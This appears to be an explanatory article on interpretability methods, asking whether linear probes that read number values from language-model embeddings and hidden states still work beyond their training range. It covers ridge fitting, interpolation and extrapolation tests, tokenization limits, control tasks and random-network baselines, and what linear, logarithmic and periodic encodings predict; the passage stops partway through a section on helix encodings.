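# Do linear probes for numbers work outside the range they were trained on?

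## Number probes, training ranges and held-out tests

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to estimate some quantity from the internal activity of a neural network. A number probe estimates the value of a number in a text. A researcher feeds a language model a sentence containing "42", records the list of activations the model computes at that point, and checks whether a weighted sum of them comes out near 42. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying what the layers of a network do. Most number probes cover a bounded set of integers, such as 0 to 99 or 0 to 999, and high accuracy within that range is often treated as evidence that language models represent numbers in general.

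### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks, or strings of one or more digits. The model has a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token embedding, which it learned in training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Each layer adds two things to each token's vector: information that a mechanism called attention collects from that token and the ones before it, and the output of a small feedforward network. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

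The embedding of "42" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden states depend on the words before it, as in "minus 42" and "page 42". A study of embeddings therefore has exactly one vector for each number token, while a study of hidden states can collect one from every sentence that contains the token.

### The probe and how researchers fit it

Write h for the vector under study, whether a hidden state or an embedding. The probe computes

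prediction = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

where w is a vector of weights, one for each of the d entries of h, and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b and leaves the language model alone. Geometrically, w picks out one direction in the space of vectors, and the prediction depends only on how far h lies along it.

Fitting requires examples, each a vector hᵢ with its true value yᵢ. Least squares picks the w and b that make the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)², as small as possible. For number probes this often fails to settle the matter. The vector h may have thousands of entries, while the integers from 0 to 99 supply at most a hundred embeddings, and with more weights than examples infinitely many choices of w can fit the examples equally well. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard published in 1970, breaks the tie with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

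Σ(yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²).

Any λ above zero gives a unique solution. A larger λ pushes the weights towards zero and the predictions towards the average of the training values. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, set λ to 0.1 for all their probes. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which applies ridge probes to places and dates, instead tries several values of λ and keeps the one that best predicts training examples left out of the fit. For most of its data, it tries twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000.

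The researcher must also decide whether the probe should predict a number's value or its logarithm. Zhu and colleagues used numbers of two to ten digits, so squared errors in the raw values would have been far larger for the billions than for the tens. They therefore had the probe predict log₂ of the value. An error of 0.1 on that scale is about 7% of the value, which is less than 1 at 10 and about 72 at 1,000. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tried both targets on the integers from 0 to 999. Their logarithmic version computes exp(w · h + b) − 1, where subtracting 1 accommodates zero, which has no logarithm. The choice of target depends partly on numerical convenience and partly on a guess about how the model's vectors vary with value.

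### Four scores that can disagree

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, in the same units as the numbers themselves. R² compares the squared errors with those of a lazy rival that answers with the mean of the true values every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a baseline that always predicts the mean of the true values has an R² of 0, and a probe that does worse than this baseline has a negative R². Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, and it is 1 if they fall exactly on any rising line. Exact accuracy is the strictest measure. It is the share of predictions that equal the true value after rounding to the nearest integer.

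In a hypothetical example, the true values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Probe A returns nine tenths of each value (9, 18, 27, 36, 45) and probe B returns half (5, 10, 15, 20, 25).

| | Correlation | R² | RMSE | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 1 | 0.945 | 3.3 | 0% |
| Probe B | 1 | −0.375 | 16.6 | 0% |

Both correlations are perfect, but every answer is wrong. By R², Probe B does worse than always guessing the mean, which the correlation doesn't show. Real probes have a similar but less severe mismatch between correlation and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' probes gave predictions that correlated closely with the true values, yet fewer than half were within 1% of the number.

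R² also depends on the width of the range. An RMSE of 20 gives a mediocre R² of about 0.52 on the integers from 0 to 99, but an R² above 0.99 on the integers from 0 to 999, because those numbers are more spread out. Exact accuracy or RMSE is therefore a better guide than R² to whether a probe can tell 612 from 613.

### Inside the range, outside it, and in other notation

A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples without learning anything general, so researchers score it on examples it wasn't trained on. The meaning of the score depends on which examples they hold out.

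Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, shuffled the integers in a range, fitted their probes on 80% of them and tested the probes on the other 20%. This tests interpolation, because the held-out numbers are new to the probe but lie inside the training range, the span of values used to fit it. For the range 0 to 99, the shuffle scatters 20 held-out numbers among 80 training numbers. If 37 is held out, there is about a 65% chance that both 36 and 38 are in the training set, and about a 96% chance that at least one of them is. A good score rules out pure memorisation, since the probe had no examples of the held-out numbers to copy, but the test includes no three-digit numbers. It comes closest to leaving the training range when the shuffle holds out 99, which happens one time in five.

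Kadlčík and colleagues divided the integers from 0 to 999 into twenty parts, fitted a probe on nineteen, tested it on the remaining fifty numbers, and repeated this until every integer had been tested. This tests interpolation thoroughly, but like a single split, it doesn't test the probe on numbers outside that range.

An extrapolation test scores the probe on values below the smallest training number or above the largest, for instance by training on 0 to 99 and testing on 100 to 199. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same task. Their prompts contained lists of 3 to 15 words, and a ridge probe estimated the list's length from the hidden state just before the model answered. When they left out one length between 11 and 14 and trained on all the others, the probe's estimate for the missing length was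 correct more than 70% of the time. It was never correct when they trained on lengths 3 to 10 and tested on 11 to 15.

Outside the training range, scores can drop to values that look odd at first. A probe that answered 99 for every integer from 100 to 199 would have an R² of about −3.1, and its correlation would be undefined because its predictions never vary.

A held-out test can also keep the values and change the notation. The numerals 570 and 5.7 × 10² represent the same quantity but share few tokens. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted ridge-style linear probes to the last token of such numerals, and a probe fitted on one notation did much worse on the other. Similarly, a probe fitted on artificial prompts can be tested on real text. A random split of the integers 0 to 99 in a single prompt template tests none of these changes.

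A probe trained on hidden states may also be tested on numbers from its training set, because one number can occur in many sentences. If a researcher splits the data by sentence, 37 may end up in both the training set and the test set, and the score then measures only whether the probe works on new sentences. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), which studies numbers in natural-language text, avoids this by using different numbers in the two sets.

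### Why so many ranges stop at 999

The limit comes from tokenizers. In Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, every integer from 0 to 999 has its own token and therefore its own embedding. Integers from 1,000 upwards have no single embedding to probe. Kadlčík and colleagues selected their models for this property. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to set the limit of their main range in *Convergent Evolution*. They count 1,000 single-token integers in Llama 3 and in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and 819 in OpenAI's older GPT-2.

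Gaps of that sort arise from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a body of text. Nothing in it respects arithmetic. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, show that in GPT-3 a number such as 710 can have a token of its own while 711 does not. Many developers have since imposed a rule on digits:

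| Rule | Examples | 99 | 100 | 999 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | PaLM, Llama 2, Qwen | 9·9 | 1·0·0 | 9·9·9 | 1·0·0·0 |
| Groups of up to three digits, from the left | GPT-4, Llama 3 | 99 | 100 | 999 | 100·0 |

Both rules are still in use. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), which checked the integers from 1 to 1,000, reports that Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Microsoft's Phi-4 gives each integer up to 999 its own token. Outsiders have to infer the rule for closed models. Desyatirikov (2026) concludes in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that Anthropic's Claude models probably group digits in threes, based on token counts he collected in September 2026.

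When the tokenizer splits a number into several tokens, researchers must choose which vector to probe. They usually choose the hidden state of the last token, because attention can by then have gathered information from all the earlier ones. Under the grouping rule, 1000 and 2000 both end in the token "0", so their embeddings at that position are identical, and information about the leading digit can reach it only through the model's layers. Fu and colleagues call this a harder test for that reason. A probe fitted on the embeddings of 0 to 999 can't be used in the same way on a multi-token number, which has no single embedding, and a probe fitted on hidden states is applied to vectors that the model assembled differently.

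An extrapolation test may change both the size of the number and the form of the input. Cacioli (2026) reports in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* that the number of tokens rises between 9 and 10, and again between 99 and 100, in the versions of Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi that he examined, but stays the same in Llama 3. If a probe fits 0 to 99 and fails on 100 to 199, the token count could therefore be the cause in Qwen, for example, but not in Llama 3. Even in Llama 3, the written numeral gains a digit. Training on 100 to 499 and testing on 500 to 999 would keep the form fixed in all of these models, because every number has three digits and takes three tokens in the first four models and one in Llama 3.

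Suppose a probe fitted on part of the range 0 to 999 recovers every held-out integer in that range. This success might support any of three claims about larger numbers, such as 1,000 or a million. The first is about the probe, that the same w and b would give the right answers there too. The second is about the encoding, meaning the way the model's vectors vary with the value of a number. It says that the encoding's pattern, whether equal steps, equal ratios, repeating cycles or separate digits, continues beyond the range. The third is about the model, that it can compare and add larger numbers as well as small ones. One of these claims can be true when another is false. An encoding can continue in perfect order along a path that a straight-line formula doesn't fit, and a model may add seven-digit numbers correctly even though a probe fitted on three-digit numbers gives the wrong value for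 all of them.

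## Why accuracy inside the range leaves the rest undetermined

Training examples determine a probe's weights only along the directions that the training vectors span. The vector for a larger number may lie partly in some other direction, where the weights depend only on the fitting procedure.

### The part of a vector that training leaves open

The span of the training vectors h₁, …, hₙ is the set of all vectors that scaling and adding them can produce. Any weight vector w splits into a part u inside the span and a part v at right angles to it. Since v · hᵢ = 0 for every training vector,

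w · hᵢ = u · hᵢ + v · hᵢ = u · hᵢ.

So v has no effect on any training prediction. But it makes w longer, because |w|² = |u|² + |v|², and ridge regression penalises length. The best ridge weights therefore have v = 0 and lie in the span. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves this by the same argument. The constant b makes little difference. If the penalty doesn't apply to it, the weights lie in the span of the differences between the training vectors and their mean, which is no larger.

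Now take the vector h* of a number outside the training range and split it in the same way, into a part p inside the span and a part q at right angles to it. The ridge probe returns

w · h* + b = w · p + b,

and q drops out. But consider the weights w′ = w + c q / |q|², where c is any number at all. They give the same predictions as w on every training example, and their prediction for h* is higher by exactly c. As long as q isn't zero, there is a weight vector that matches the ridge probe on all the training data and returns 150 for the new number, another that returns 7, and another that returns minus a million.

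### A worked example in three dimensions

Imagine a model whose vectors have three entries. For numbers up to 6, the first entry is the number itself. From 7 upwards the first entry stays at 6 and the third entry holds the excess:

h(n) = (n, 1, 0) for n = 0, …, 6, and h(n) = (6, 1, n − 6) for n = 7, 8, …

The second entry is always 1, so its weight acts as the constant b. When a researcher fits a probe on the numbers 0 to 6, all seven training vectors have a third entry of zero, so ridge regression sets the third weight to exactly zero. With λ = 0.1, the weights are about (0.997, 0.010, 0), and they approach (1, 0, 0) as λ approaches zero.

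The vector for 10 is (6, 1, 4). Its part inside the span is (6, 1, 0), and its part outside is (0, 0, 4).

| Weights | Error on 0 to 6 | Prediction for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | none | 6 |
| (1, 0, 1) | none | 10 |
| (1, 0, −2) | none | −2 |
| (1, 0, 100) | none | 406 |

The weights (1, 0, 1) give the right answer for every number, however large. But (1, 0, 100) fits the training data equally well, and ridge regression gives (1, 0, 0) instead of either because it has a smaller norm. With the same training data, the first entry could instead have kept growing, so that the vector for 10 was (10, 1, 4). Then (1, 0, 0) would have been right, and (1, 0, 1) would have returned 14 instead of 10.

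Fitting the probe by gradient descent, in small steps from a starting guess, may give yet another answer. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that, without a penalty, the steps never change the part of the starting weights that lies outside the span. If the third weight starts at 0.5, it stays at 0.5, and the probe returns 8 for the number 10. Two runs from different random starts can therefore agree on every training number but give different values for every larger one. A ridge penalty removes this dependence on the start, but only by pushing the third weight to zero, which is the wrong value in this example.

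Real vectors leave many more directions undetermined. Eighty training embeddings with 4,096 entries each span at most 80 dimensions, so at least 4,016 are unconstrained. Hidden states are more plentiful, since a hundred numbers in fifty sentences each give 5,000 vectors, which may span the whole space. Even then, the training vectors may constrain some directions only weakly. Along each principal direction of the training vectors, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by s² / (s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the training vectors' squared coordinates in that direction. With λ = 0.1, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 99.9% of its weight and a direction with s² = 0.01 keeps 9%. If larger numbers differ from smaller ones mainly along a direction in which the training vectors vary little, the probe will largely miss the difference. Its remaining weight in that direction may reflect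 differences between sentences more than differences in value.

The argument also applies to a held-out number inside the range, since the embedding of 37 need not lie in the span of the other embeddings. A good interpolation score is therefore evidence that the part of each held-out vector that lies inside the span is enough to place the number among its neighbours. There is no such evidence for 100 to 199 until the probe is tested on those numbers.

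### Perfect fits, shuffled labels and control tasks

The score on the training numbers is much weaker evidence. Take three vectors, (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), with the values 7, 8 and 9. The weights (7, 1, 1) fit them exactly. Shuffle the values to 9, 7 and 8, and the weights (9, −2, 1) fit those exactly too. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes the general case. When vectors have more entries than there are examples, some choice of weights almost always fits every example exactly, whatever the labels. With n examples and p entries, the exact solutions form a space of dimension p − n. Cacioli fit 26 values perfectly in 4,096 dimensions, but shuffled values would almost certainly have allowed a perfect fit too.

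An exact fit to the training data doesn't show whether a model has learned a real pattern or an arbitrary list of labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. One network reached 100% accuracy on its training images in both cases. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about the level of guessing, after training on the random ones. An exact fit is not a defect in itself. Such fits often predict new data well, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines why.

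Testing on held-out values does make that distinction. If a researcher shuffles the labels for the numbers 0 to 99 and trains a probe on 80 of them, the probe can still fit those 80, but there is no reason to expect its predictions for the other 20 to be better than guesses.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a related check for probes that label words. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The probe can then succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, probes for parts of speech gave these results:

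| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network was no better in practice than the linear probe on the real task, but it was much better at memorising. The linear probe also memorised a good deal.

For a number probe, the control task would give 37 some random value, say 812, and use it in every sentence that contains 37. How much this adds depends on the split. If the test set has new sentences with old numbers, a probe can do well by recognising each number, and the control task measures how well that works. If the test set has new numbers, it already checks for most of what the control task would detect, since no probe can predict random values that weren't in its training data. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task can't exceed the share of test words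 that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on this basis, because the best possible solution to one is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unseen words.

Control accuracy doesn't measure only the probe, either. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a study of ways to extract linguistic information from language models, it dropped substantially when the model under study had random weights, so the paper concludes that it also depends on the vectors. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports control accuracies between 49.8% and 50.2%, about chance level, on a two-way parity task where the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Such results rule out memorisation, but a control task on 0 to 99 includes no numbers above 99.

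### Accurate probes on random networks

Even when a probe has learned a real pattern, that pattern may not come from the model's training. Hewitt and Liang also ran their linear probe on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. The probe labelled 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Wallace and colleagues also found that number probes could be accurate on an untrained network.

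Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why this should happen. Take a large set of random features of a number n, for instance cos(ωn + φ) with ω and φ drawn at random for each feature. None of them resembles n, but over a bounded range a weighted sum of enough of them can come as close to n as one likes. Their theorem makes this precise for k quantities that are smooth enough to be weighted averages of such features. With probability at least 1 − δ, some linear readout has a mean squared error of at most ε if the number of features d satisfies

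d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ),

where K bounds the size of each feature and R measures how complicated the quantities are in terms of the features. Each added feature works like another sample in an average, so making the error ten times smaller takes at most ten times as many features.

The error in this theorem is an average over the distribution the examples are drawn from. If the examples are the integers 0 to 99, the theorem does not apply to the error at 100. A probe on random features can therefore work inside the range for reasons that have no bearing on its accuracy outside it.

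### What a linear world model requires

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast random features with what they call a linear world model, in which the quantities account for most of the variation in the vectors. For a single number, first rescale the value to z, with mean 0 and variance 1. The definition then reads

h = az + μ + ε, with E[εz] = 0 and E|ε|² ≤ σ²|a|².

Here E is the average over examples, a is a fixed direction, μ is the mean vector and ε is everything in h that isn't linear in the value. σ² bounds the ratio of the variance of ε to the variance that the value explains. If σ² is 0, all the vectors lie on one straight line, and equal differences in value correspond to equal distances along it. A successful probe requires only that some weighted sum of the entries of h gives the value, even if the value explains very little of the variance in h.

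They propose three measurements to tell the two situations apart. Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards and predicts the whole vector from the value:

R²_rev = 1 − E|h − ĥ(z)|² / E|h − μ|² = |a|² / (|a|² + E|ε|²),

where ĥ(z) is the best linear prediction of h. Suppose a vector has 100 entries of equal variance, one of which is the value while the other 99 are unrelated to it. An ordinary probe then gets an R² of 1, and reverse predictivity is 0.01. A single number can't explain more variance than the vectors have along their longest axis, the first principal component. For r independent quantities the ceiling is the share of variance in the first r components, and a low score has to be read against it.

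Spectral concentration asks whether the longest axes follow the quantities at all, regardless of how long they are. It averages, over the first r components, the share of each component's variance that is linear in the quantities:

SC = (1/r) × (R²₁ + … + R²ᵣ),

where R²ⱼ is the score for predicting component j from the quantities. For a single number this is just the squared correlation between the value and the first principal component.

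Out-of-distribution generalization (R²_OOD), the last of the three, is the R² of a probe fitted under one condition and scored only on examples from another. Testing a probe on numbers outside its training range is one version.

### The simulation

To see whether the measurements work, Kutluozen and colleagues built a case in which they knew the true quantities. They drew points at random from a square with sides from −1 to 1, passed each point through 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the result to a small neural network of adjustable width. One version of the network kept its random weights. They trained two others to report the point's coordinates, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because reading a quantity from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so it favours networks in which the coordinates dominate. At a width of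 1,024 they found:

| Network | Ordinary R² | R²_rev | SC | R²_OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.996 | about 1 | 1.000 |
| Trained, without it | 1.000 | 0.786 | about 1 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.713 | 0.892 |

The ordinary probe scores the same on all three networks, and its score on the random network was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. Reverse predictivity clearly distinguishes the three.

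For the out-of-distribution score, they fitted the probe on points less than 0.8 from the centre of the square and tested it on the rest. The test set is large, since about half of the square lies outside that circle, but the extrapolation is mild. Each coordinate reaches at most 1, which is 25% beyond its largest training value, and a point such as (0.7, 0.7) counts as outside even though both coordinates are within the training range. For integers, this would be more like training on numbers up to 800 and testing up to 1,000 than training on two-digit numbers and testing on three-digit ones. The random cosines also have typical wavelengths of roughly the side of the square, so they can't change much between the circle and the corners, which probably helps the random network. At smaller widths, its out-of-distribution score was clearly below that of the trained networks.

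The real networks in the study are all vision models. On computer-drawn scenes, a probe on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, recovered the positions of people and animals with an average R² of 0.88. Reverse predictivity was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. Across the study's datasets, even the best encoders reached only about half the ceiling. According to the study, the measurements would apply unchanged to language models, but it leaves that to future work.

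One of their smaller experiments is similar to testing a number probe. They drew faces with adjustable features, fitted probes on part of each feature's range and tested them on the rest. For the radius of the face, the probe on the trained network had an R² of 0.96 outside the training range, compared with 0.20 for the probe on a network with random weights. For skin hue, which is circular, both probes had a negative R². For skin saturation, the probe on the random network did better than the probe on the trained one.

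### What a failed extrapolation test implies

If the vectors for successive numbers are evenly spaced along a single straight line, both inside and outside the training range, a probe that is accurate inside the range will be close to correct outside it. So if a probe is accurate inside the range but clearly fails outside it, the vectors are not evenly spaced along one line across both ranges.

Whether a probe clearly works outside its training range depends on the score. Suppose a probe is trained on 0 to 99 with ridge regression, which pulls its predictions towards the training mean and gives it a slope of 0.99 instead of 1. Its error inside the range is at most 0.495, so every prediction rounds to the right integer. The error is 0.505 at 100 and grows from there, so exact accuracy falls from 100% inside the range to 0% on 100 to 199, even though the encoding is perfectly linear and R²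 on the new numbers is still 0.999.

A probe can fail outside its training range even when value is the "dominant" source of variance. In the three-entry example, value accounts for about 80% of the variance in the vectors for 0 to 12, which most people would call dominant. But the probe fitted on 0 to 6 returns 6 for every number from 7 to 12, and its R² there is −4.2. Failure excludes a linear world model only if σ² is small, and how small it must be depends on where the leftover variation lies. Variation spread thinly over all numbers does little harm, but variation that starts at the edge of the training range can ruin every prediction beyond it.

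The same example shows that a failed extrapolation test implies little about the encoding as a whole. The vectors keep every number distinct and in order, with steps of equal length, but their path changes direction at 6. A single linear formula still fits all of them, and a researcher could find it by fitting one probe on both ranges together, which is a sensible next step after any such failure. Smooth curves cause the same problem, and Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a quantity encoded faithfully along a curve gets low scores on their measurements.

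A probe can also fail because it is linear. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its vectors have entries by letting the concepts' directions overlap. Each concept still has its own direction, but recovering it takes a nonlinear method. The literature review in *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative probing result as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a property can't be read linearly at the chosen point in the network. For numbers, the change in digits or tokens at 100 or 1,000 could also cause the failure.

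### What a passed extrapolation test implies

Passing a test on new numbers shows only that the probe works on the numbers tested. In the three-entry example, a probe fitted on 0 to 3 gets 4, 5 and 6 right but fails at 7. Training on 0 to 199 and testing on 200 to 299 moves the boundary, but the span argument applies again at 300.

A pass also doesn't show that the model learned a linear encoding. The random network in the simulation reached 0.892 outside its training region, and random weights beat trained ones on skin saturation. The other measurements have the same weakness. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a plain background, DINOv3 had a reverse predictivity of 0.61 with random weights and 0.09 with trained ones. Kutluozen and colleagues say this happens because a few simple factors account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so a network that stays close to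 its input scores well without having learned anything. Written numbers also have obvious regularities of this sort. For example, 150 and 151 share two digits.

Passing the test is stronger evidence if an untrained copy of the model fails it. In the face-radius result, the trained model's R² was 0.96 and the untrained copy's was 0.20, which is good evidence that training produced something that extends beyond the fitted range. The 0.96 alone would have left open whether any sufficiently wide network could match it. How far the test extrapolates matters for the same reason, because slowly varying random features can stay roughly linear just past the last training value and deviate further out.

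## What four encodings predict beyond the range

Different encodings lead to different errors outside the training range, so the errors can help identify the encoding. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on the numbers from 0 to 99, then applies it to 347 and 1,000. Let f(n) be the probe's prediction for n. Assume that the encoding follows the same rule at every size and that the ridge penalty is small enough to ignore.

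Experiments on language models have found signs of four encodings. In a linear encoding, the vector for a number n is h(n) = μ + na, where μ and a are fixed vectors, so equal steps in value move it equally far along one direction. In a logarithmic encoding, h(n) = μ + ln(n)a, so equal ratios move it equally far, and the distance from 10 to 20 is the same as from 100 to 200. A periodic encoding consists of pairs of entries, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), that repeat with period T. A digit encoding has a separate part for each decimal digit, so 47 and 347 differ only in the part for the hundreds.

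### Linear encoding

Without noise, a probe that fits a linear encoding on 0 to 99 is exact everywhere, and it returns 347 and 1,000. Noise changes this. Suppose the vector's position along a corresponds to n + δ instead of n, where δ is random, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 in units of value. The differences between the sentences that contain the number could cause such variation. Least squares then gives the slope

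Cov(n + δ, n) / Var(n + δ) = V / (V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the training numbers and σ² is the variance of the noise. For the integers 0 to 99, V is (100² − 1)/12 = 833.25, so the slope is 833.25/933.25, or about 0.89. The fitted line passes through the mean of the training numbers, 49.5, and the average prediction is

f(n) = 49.5 + 0.893 (n − 49.5).

This gives 315 for 347 and 898 for 1,000. R² inside the range is also 0.89.

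Inside the range, the smaller slope works best. If a vector's position corresponds to 115, some of that must be noise, because no training number is above 99, so a lower prediction is better. For a number that really is 1,000, the same correction makes the prediction about 100 too low.

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) derives this formula for measurements of stars and shows that more training examples don't remove the effect. A more flexible probe doesn't help either. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025) reports that a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on noisy inputs, shrank its predictions by the same factor as linear regression did. Changing the strength of the penalty on large weights made no difference.

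Less noise or a wider training range improves the predictions. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) averages each number's hidden states over five sentences. If the noise is independent between sentences, averaging reduces the noise variance from 100 to 20 and raises the prediction for 1,000 from 898 to 978. Training on 0 to 999 with the original noise gives a slope of 0.999.

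### Logarithmic encoding

For a logarithmic encoding, a probe that predicts the value has to fit a straight line to a curve. The calculation is simplest if the training numbers are spread evenly over the whole interval from 0 to 100. Then ln n has a mean of ln 100 − 1 and a variance of 1, and its covariance with n is 25. The slope is therefore 25, and

f(n) = 50 + 25 (ln n − ln 100 + 1) = 75 + 25 ln(n/100).

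R² is 25² / (1 × 833.3) = 0.75. The probe predicts 106 for 347, 133 for 1,000 and only 305 for a million, because multiplying a number by ten adds only about 58 to the prediction. Using only the integers from 1 to 100 changes the results slightly: R² is 0.80, and the predictions for 347 and 1,000 are 112 and 142.

An R² of 0.75 would make most researchers suspicious, but fitting the probe on 50 to 100 instead raises it to 0.992, with a typical error of 1.3. The probe still returns only 188 for 347 and 265 for 1,000. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) notes that logarithms look linear over small intervals and suggests that some reports of linear encodings may come from narrow ranges.

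A range is narrow in this sense when the ratio of its ends is small. The R² is the same from 500 to 1,000 as from 50 to 100, even though the first range is ten times as wide, because both double from end to end. From 100 to 999 it is still 0.93. Training only on large numbers is therefore a poor way to tell a linear encoding from a logarithmic one. Including small numbers makes the curve much easier to see.

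These figures assume that the vectors contain only ln n. If they also contain other functions of n, the probe can use them to fit the training range more closely. Adding (ln n)² to the features raises R² on 0 to 100 from 0.75 to 0.94, but the prediction for 1,000 rises only from 133 to 236.

Predicting the logarithm removes the error, because ln n is a linear function of the vector. The fitted probe returns ln 347 and ln 1,000, and exponentiating gives the right numbers. Zhu and colleagues' target was log₂ n, so a logarithmic encoding would produce their good fits, although they conclude that models encode the value of numbers linearly. Cacioli explains the apparent conflict between their results and AlQuabeh and colleagues' by saying that a logarithmic encoding is close enough to linear locally for linear probes to work. That is true over a narrow range, but the choice of target matters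 far more over Zhu and colleagues' range of two to ten digits.

The logarithmic target has its own risks. Noise that shrinks the slope to 0.89 now shrinks the predicted logarithm, and 1,000 becomes about 700 instead of 898. If the encoding is in fact linear, the result is much worse. Fitting ln n to a linear encoding on 0 to 100 gives

ln f(n) = 2.105 + 0.03n.

Its R² on the logarithms is again 0.75, but it predicts about 270,000 for 347 and 88 trillion for 1,000. The wrong target thus makes a probe's predictions far too low in one case and far too high in the other, so it is worth trying both targets.

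### Periodic encoding

If every period in a periodic encoding divides 100 evenly, adding 100 to a number moves each wave through a whole number of cycles, so 47, 147 and 347 have identical vectors. Any probe, linear or not, then gives the same output for all three. A probe that is exact inside the range returns 47 for 347 and 0 for 1,000.

It may seem odd that waves can reproduce a steadily rising value at all. Over one cycle of 100, the values 0 to 99 form a single ramp, and a sum of waves with periods 100, 50, 33⅓, 25 and so on can approximate it. The wave with period 100/k accounts for a share of about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first ten waves therefore give

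R² ≈ (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 0.94.

Most of the remaining error is near the ends, where the ramp would have to fall from 99 back to 0 in a single step. The ten-wave probe returns 39.5 for both 0 and 1,000, and 48.5 for both 47 and 347. The test for a periodic encoding is therefore whether the probe gives 347 the same answer as 47, even if that answer isn't exactly 47.

Fu and colleagues find periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examine. Together, waves with these periods repeat every ten numbers, so they explain less than 1% of the variance in the values from 0 to 99. Adding a wave with period 100 raises this to 62%. An accurate value probe on this range must therefore use features that vary more slowly than the units digit, such as additional long waves, a linear term or a separate tens digit.

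Longer periods can produce an almost perfect fit and still fail outside the range. A single wave with period 1,000 is nearly straight over its first tenth, so a probe using only that wave has an R² above 0.9999 on 0 to 99. The probe returns 203 for 347 and about 0 for 1,000, and it never returns more than about 210.

A construction from one of Fu and colleagues' proofs shows how linear and repeating encodings can look the same in training. They split each number into a remainder r and a block m, so that n = r + mT, and set the embedding to Ar + Bm. With T = 100, every training number from 0 to 99 has m = 0, and the probe learns to divide by A. For 347, r is 47 and m is 3, so

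f(347) = 47 + 3B/A.

None of the training vectors depends on B. If B = 100A, the encoding is linear and the probe predicts 347. If B = 0, the encoding repeats and the probe predicts 47. If B = −10A, the probe predicts 17.

Some probes can only output numbers from a fixed set, whatever the encoding. The sinusoidal probe in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* scores each integer from 0 to 999 by comparing a linear map of the hidden state with fitted sine waves evaluated at that integer, then picks the integer with the highest score. Because the probe can't output 1,000, its failure on 1,000 would be no evidence about the encoding. A researcher could evaluate the same waves at larger integers, but if their combined pattern repeats, several integers would get the same score.

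### The helix

A helix combines a linear term with periodic ones. If the periodic part is a single wave, the vectors wind around an axis as the number grows, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, use a generalized version with one linear term and four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100. A linear probe on such an encoding has the form

f(n) = b + un + Σ [p_T cos(2πn/T) + q_T sin(2πn/T)],

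where the sum runs over the four periods and u is the fitted weight on the linear term, in units of value. Adding 100 to n leaves every wave unchanged, so

f(n + 100) − f(n) = 100u.

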